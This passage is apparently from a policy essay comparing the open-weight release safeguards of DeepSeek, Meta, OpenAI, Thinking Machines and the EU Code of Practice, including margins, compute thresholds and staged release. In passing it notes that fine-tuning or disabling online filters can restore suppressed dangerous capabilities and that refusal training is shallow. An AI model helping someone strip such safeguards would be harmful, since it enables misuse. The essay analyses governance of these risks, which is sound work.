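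Switching off the filters does not change the model DeepSeek trained. The detailed summary by 程 mentions no test in which DeepSeek would fine-tune the model first, and it doesn't give a size or time period for the L3 margin. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgment rather than numerical limits and does not promise to publish its full margin analysis. DeepSeek would be unusually well placed to add a fine-tuning test because it used R1's solutions to fine-tune six older models in 2025.

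The tiers also depend on how other companies' models score. Suppose, with invented scores, that a red line is at 70, the best open model scores 60 and the best closed model scores 80. A new model that scores 75 is past the red line but only in L2, which does not explicitly require a documented margin. The red-line analysis should catch the problem, and DeepSeek says it will not proceed if the remaining risk is unacceptable. But it would be simpler and safer to require the margin whenever a model comes close to a red line, whatever its tier.

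L1 has a similar weakness, since another developer's dangerous release would raise the threshold below which DeepSeek needs only an ordinary assessment. Under the policy, when DeepSeek estimates a risk, it will record the cumulative contribution as well as the marginal one, along with the severity, the likelihood and the sources of uncertainty. This could limit the drift, because a long series of small increases should become visible if DeepSeek takes the cumulative figure seriously.

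An ethics committee of at least seven people oversees the policy. Its members come from management, safety, legal, policy, product and other teams, so some of those judging a release may also want it to happen. DeepSeek requires the teams that run safety evaluations to be independent of those that manage releases, which helps limit this conflict of interest.

*DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), reports that the policy had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by 4 December, and describes its contents from copies that other people had saved. The removal might mean a correction, a change of mind or nothing much. Until DeepSeek explains it, outsiders should be cautious about treating the policy as a commitment.

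Guancha also reports that Alibaba and Tencent recently announced steps to make their advanced models less able to carry out cyberattacks, because of the risks of open weights. This lowers *c* in the release condition and widens the margin. How much of that margin lasts depends on the companies' methods, since other people can often restore a suppressed ability with modest training.

### Meta's framework and the European rules

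The February 2025 version of Meta's Frontier AI Framework starts from specific catastrophes in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons. If a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of the threat scenarios, and Meta can't reduce the risk, Meta stops developing it. If the model would help significantly but not enough to enable the scenario, Meta doesn't release it. Meta tests models with the kinds of tools and harnesses an attacker could currently use.

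Thinking about whole scenarios is sensible, because a high test score matters only if the capability it measures helps someone do something. The word "uniquely" is harder to defend for open weights, because once one company has released a model that enables a scenario, a second model no longer enables it uniquely. The framework is also based on today's tools, but the weights will still be available when better tools arrive.

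The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Meta fourth among AI companies, up from sixth, and gave DeepSeek a failing grade. These grades are only loosely relevant here because they cover far more than decisions about releasing weights, and DeepSeek's grade came five months before its policy.

The European Union comes closest to asking for the margin this problem needs. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign the safety chapter set their own limits on acceptable risk and must include a safety margin. The margin must allow for capability improvements after the assessment, tests that miss some of what a model can do, and safeguards that people get around. Testers must also elicit a model's capabilities as fully as realistic misusers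 could, which for an open model should include fine-tuning.

The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" and leaves its size to the developer. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) similarly calls for state-of-the-art elicitation and appropriate safety margins. A regulator could reasonably argue that nobody yet knows enough to prescribe a number. But a developer could then comply on paper with almost any margin, unless the regulator asks how it chose the figure.

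The safety chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations have systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate others. Gpt-oss-120b nearly matches the best closed models on some biology tests, but its training probably used less than a third of that number of operations, so the presumption probably doesn't cover it.

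The Commission's guidelines also say when someone who modifies a model becomes responsible for the result as its provider. The usual test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Applying this test to past projects gives mixed results:

- Cursor used several times the base model's computing for each of its Composer models, so both are far over the line.
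- Meta trained Code Llama's Python version on 600 billion further tokens, 30% of the two trillion used for Llama 2. An outside company that did the same would fall just short.
- The s1 project's 7 chip-hours are nowhere near the line.

A rule based on the amount of computing used makes sense for deciding who should do the paperwork, because it avoids regulating every hobbyist as a model developer, but it does little to limit capability gains after release. If someone made an improvement as large as s1's in a dangerous skill, the rule would not make them a responsible provider, so the original developer's safety margin would have to cover the gain.

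### What each approach assumes

The table compares the assumptions behind the two assessments and three sets of rules.

| Approach | Who modifies the model | Budget | Period | Reference | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues on gpt-oss | A skilled team that can't train such a model from scratch | Perhaps seven figures in computing | None; methods of 2025 | o3, other open models and OpenAI's High threshold | Below High, by an unstated amount |
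| Thinking Machines on Inkling | Someone who trains away refusals | None stated | None stated | Existing open models | None stated |
| DeepSeek's policy | Users who run the weights without the online filters | None stated | None stated | Strongest open model, leading closed models and red lines | Documented for L3; no size |
| Meta's framework (2025) | Attackers with current tools and harnesses | None stated | None; current tools | Threat scenarios | None stated |
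| EU Code of Practice | Realistic misusers for each risk | Whatever those people could manage | Must allow for later improvements; no length | Limits the developer sets | "Appropriate"; no size |

Only OpenAI states a budget, and only the EU Code explicitly requires an allowance for improvements after the assessment. Because no approach in the table does both, the approaches are difficult to check afterward. If someone improves gpt-oss in 2028 and the result passes the High threshold, OpenAI could truthfully answer that its study never covered 2028. If a developer had instead forecast that spending $1 million over three years would add at most ten points, a larger gain within those limits would show that the forecast was wrong, and other developers could learn from the error.

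A company may have an honest reason for leaving out the forecast, because estimates of yearly growth differ so much that publishing one figure could give false confidence or commit the company to a number it can't defend. Publishing a range with the reasons for it would avoid most of that problem.

### The case for release, and releasing in stages

Developers who accept these uncertainties have reasons besides commercial advantage. Thinking Machines argues that people who do a job know best what AI should do in it, and should be able to shape the models they use. If strong weights stayed private, a few companies would hold most of the expertise in training and deploying AI, and everyone else would be less able to understand or govern it. DeepSeek's reasons, according to 程, include faster research, outside inspection of how models behave, and keeping data on the user's own machines. Open weights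 also prevent a fault at one provider from disabling everyone's defenses.

Some benefits of open weights bear directly on safety. Researchers relied largely on open weights to learn how shallow most refusal training is. The winning team in a US government competition to build automated cyber defenses fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. A safety margin has to cover the capability gains from this kind of work too. A developer that prevented all improvement of its model after release would lose many of the benefits that make openness worthwhile.

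Staged release provides some of the benefits of open weights before the developer publishes them, which can't be undone. Thinking Machines suggests starting with a limited group of users, then offering monitored access to everyone, and releasing the weights only if the evidence supports it. During these stages, selected defenders could fine-tune the model and selected safety researchers could study its internals. The company thinks hosted fine-tuning provides most of the benefits of openness, which is a good argument for trying it first when a model is close to a threshold. It doesn't provide all of them, because users still depend on the provider and have to send it their data.

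A waiting period also replaces part of the forecast with a measurement. Suppose the developer of the invented model, which scores 52 against a threshold of 70, offers hosted fine-tuning for six months, and the best version that customers or its own staff produce scores 60. When the developer decides whether to open the weights, the margin is then 10 points instead of 18. If it expects another 12 points of growth over the following three years, it should keep the weights private, and it still can. Had it published at the start with a forecast of 15 points, it would have discovered the error only after the weights were public.

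Waiting gives developers a chance to stop the release and gives defenders time to repair their systems. It doesn't slow the underlying growth, and the three years begin later, when teacher models are better. Each wider stage also gives more people the chance to misuse the model, and if the schedule is slow, defenders may be practicing on a model that attackers have already moved beyond.

A staged release works only if the developer can realistically stop it. A developer that has promised open weights to customers and investors will find it hard to back out over a few points on a test, so it should decide before the first stage which results would lead it to keep the weights private. Thinking Machines says it has not yet settled these conditions and plans to publish them.
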